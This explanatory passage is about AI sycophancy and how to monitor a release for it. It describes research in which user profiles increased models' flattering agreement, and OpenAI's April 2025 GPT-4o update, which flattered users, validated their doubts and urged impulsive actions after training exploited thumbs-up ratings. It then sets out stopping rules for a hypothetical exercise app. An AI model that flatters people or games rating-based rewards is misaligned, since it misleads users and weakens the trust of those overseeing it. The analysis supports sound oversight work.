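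Personal information can make a model more sycophantic without any further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points. The profiles were synthetic and another language model graded the replies, though its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o also tended to flatter and agree with people who discussed decisions with them. A comparison of models found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time.

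The response is to check what approval does not measure. Reviewers of a coaching version of the knee app could send it pairs of messages that differ only in the person's background and compare the replies. They could also read the highest-rated conversations and ask people a month later how their knees are.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how its checks failed.

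| Check | Result | What it failed to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | No test used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage, with too little detail on sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

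OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to showing that training had exploited them. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment without figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

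OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but someone who has grown dependent on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time.

### When to stop

No one had agreed what to do if testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Before release, a team should decide which signs of harm it will watch, what level will trigger action and what the action will be. None of these signs should be part of the reward, or the system may learn to improve the measurements without reducing the harm. For the knee app, the rules might look like this:

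| Measure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury with a plausible link to the app | One case | Restore the baseline for everyone and investigate |
| People who leave within 30 days | A running score of 20, explained below | Restore the baseline and contact the leavers |
| Exercise among everyone who started, compared with the baseline group | Clearly lower at a planned check | Restore the baseline |
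| Harmful advice in highly rated conversations | One case of urging someone to exercise through severe pain | Switch off the coaching and stop training on ratings |

An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for weekly checks because repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at one check, it rises to about 19% over ten checks of a growing data set and about 32% over fifty. A running score avoids this problem. Suppose the team accepts 10% of people leaving within 30 days and wants to detect 30%. The score starts at 1. For each person who reaches day 30, the team multiplies the score by 3 if the person has left (30% ÷ 10%) and by 7/9 if not (70% ÷ 90%).

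If the true leaving rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the team checks. If six of the first 20 people leave, the score is about 22 and the team stops. The rule can't react before people reach day 30, so the team should admit new users slowly until then. The team also needs a reliable estimate of the normal leaving rate, which it can get from the baseline group.

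One named person, with a deputy, should have the authority and the technical means to restore the baseline without asking whoever wants the release to succeed. They should practise this, because the old policy may no longer work with the current software. Restoring the baseline doesn't bring back people who have deleted the app, so the team must still contact them.

Stopping too early also harms people. If the new policy is really ten points better, 100 people lose 140 sessions in total during a one-week pause. If the policy is abandoned, the next 1,000 people lose 14,000 sessions over their 70-day stays. A weak warning therefore justifies a short pause, with a fixed date for a decision, more easily than it justifies ending the policy permanently.

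Early results can also be misleading. *Notifications* (2023) quotes Meta's data scientists on an experiment that sent some people only a few Facebook notifications. Their usage fell at first and then slowly recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than they would have with the usual number. A rule based on the first weeks of usage would have ended the experiment. Higher usage doesn't mean that people were better off, but exercise could also fall and then recover if people needed time to form a habit. The team can wait to see whether a fall in exercise is temporary if it has set a limit on the fall and a date for the decision, but it should act after the first serious injury.
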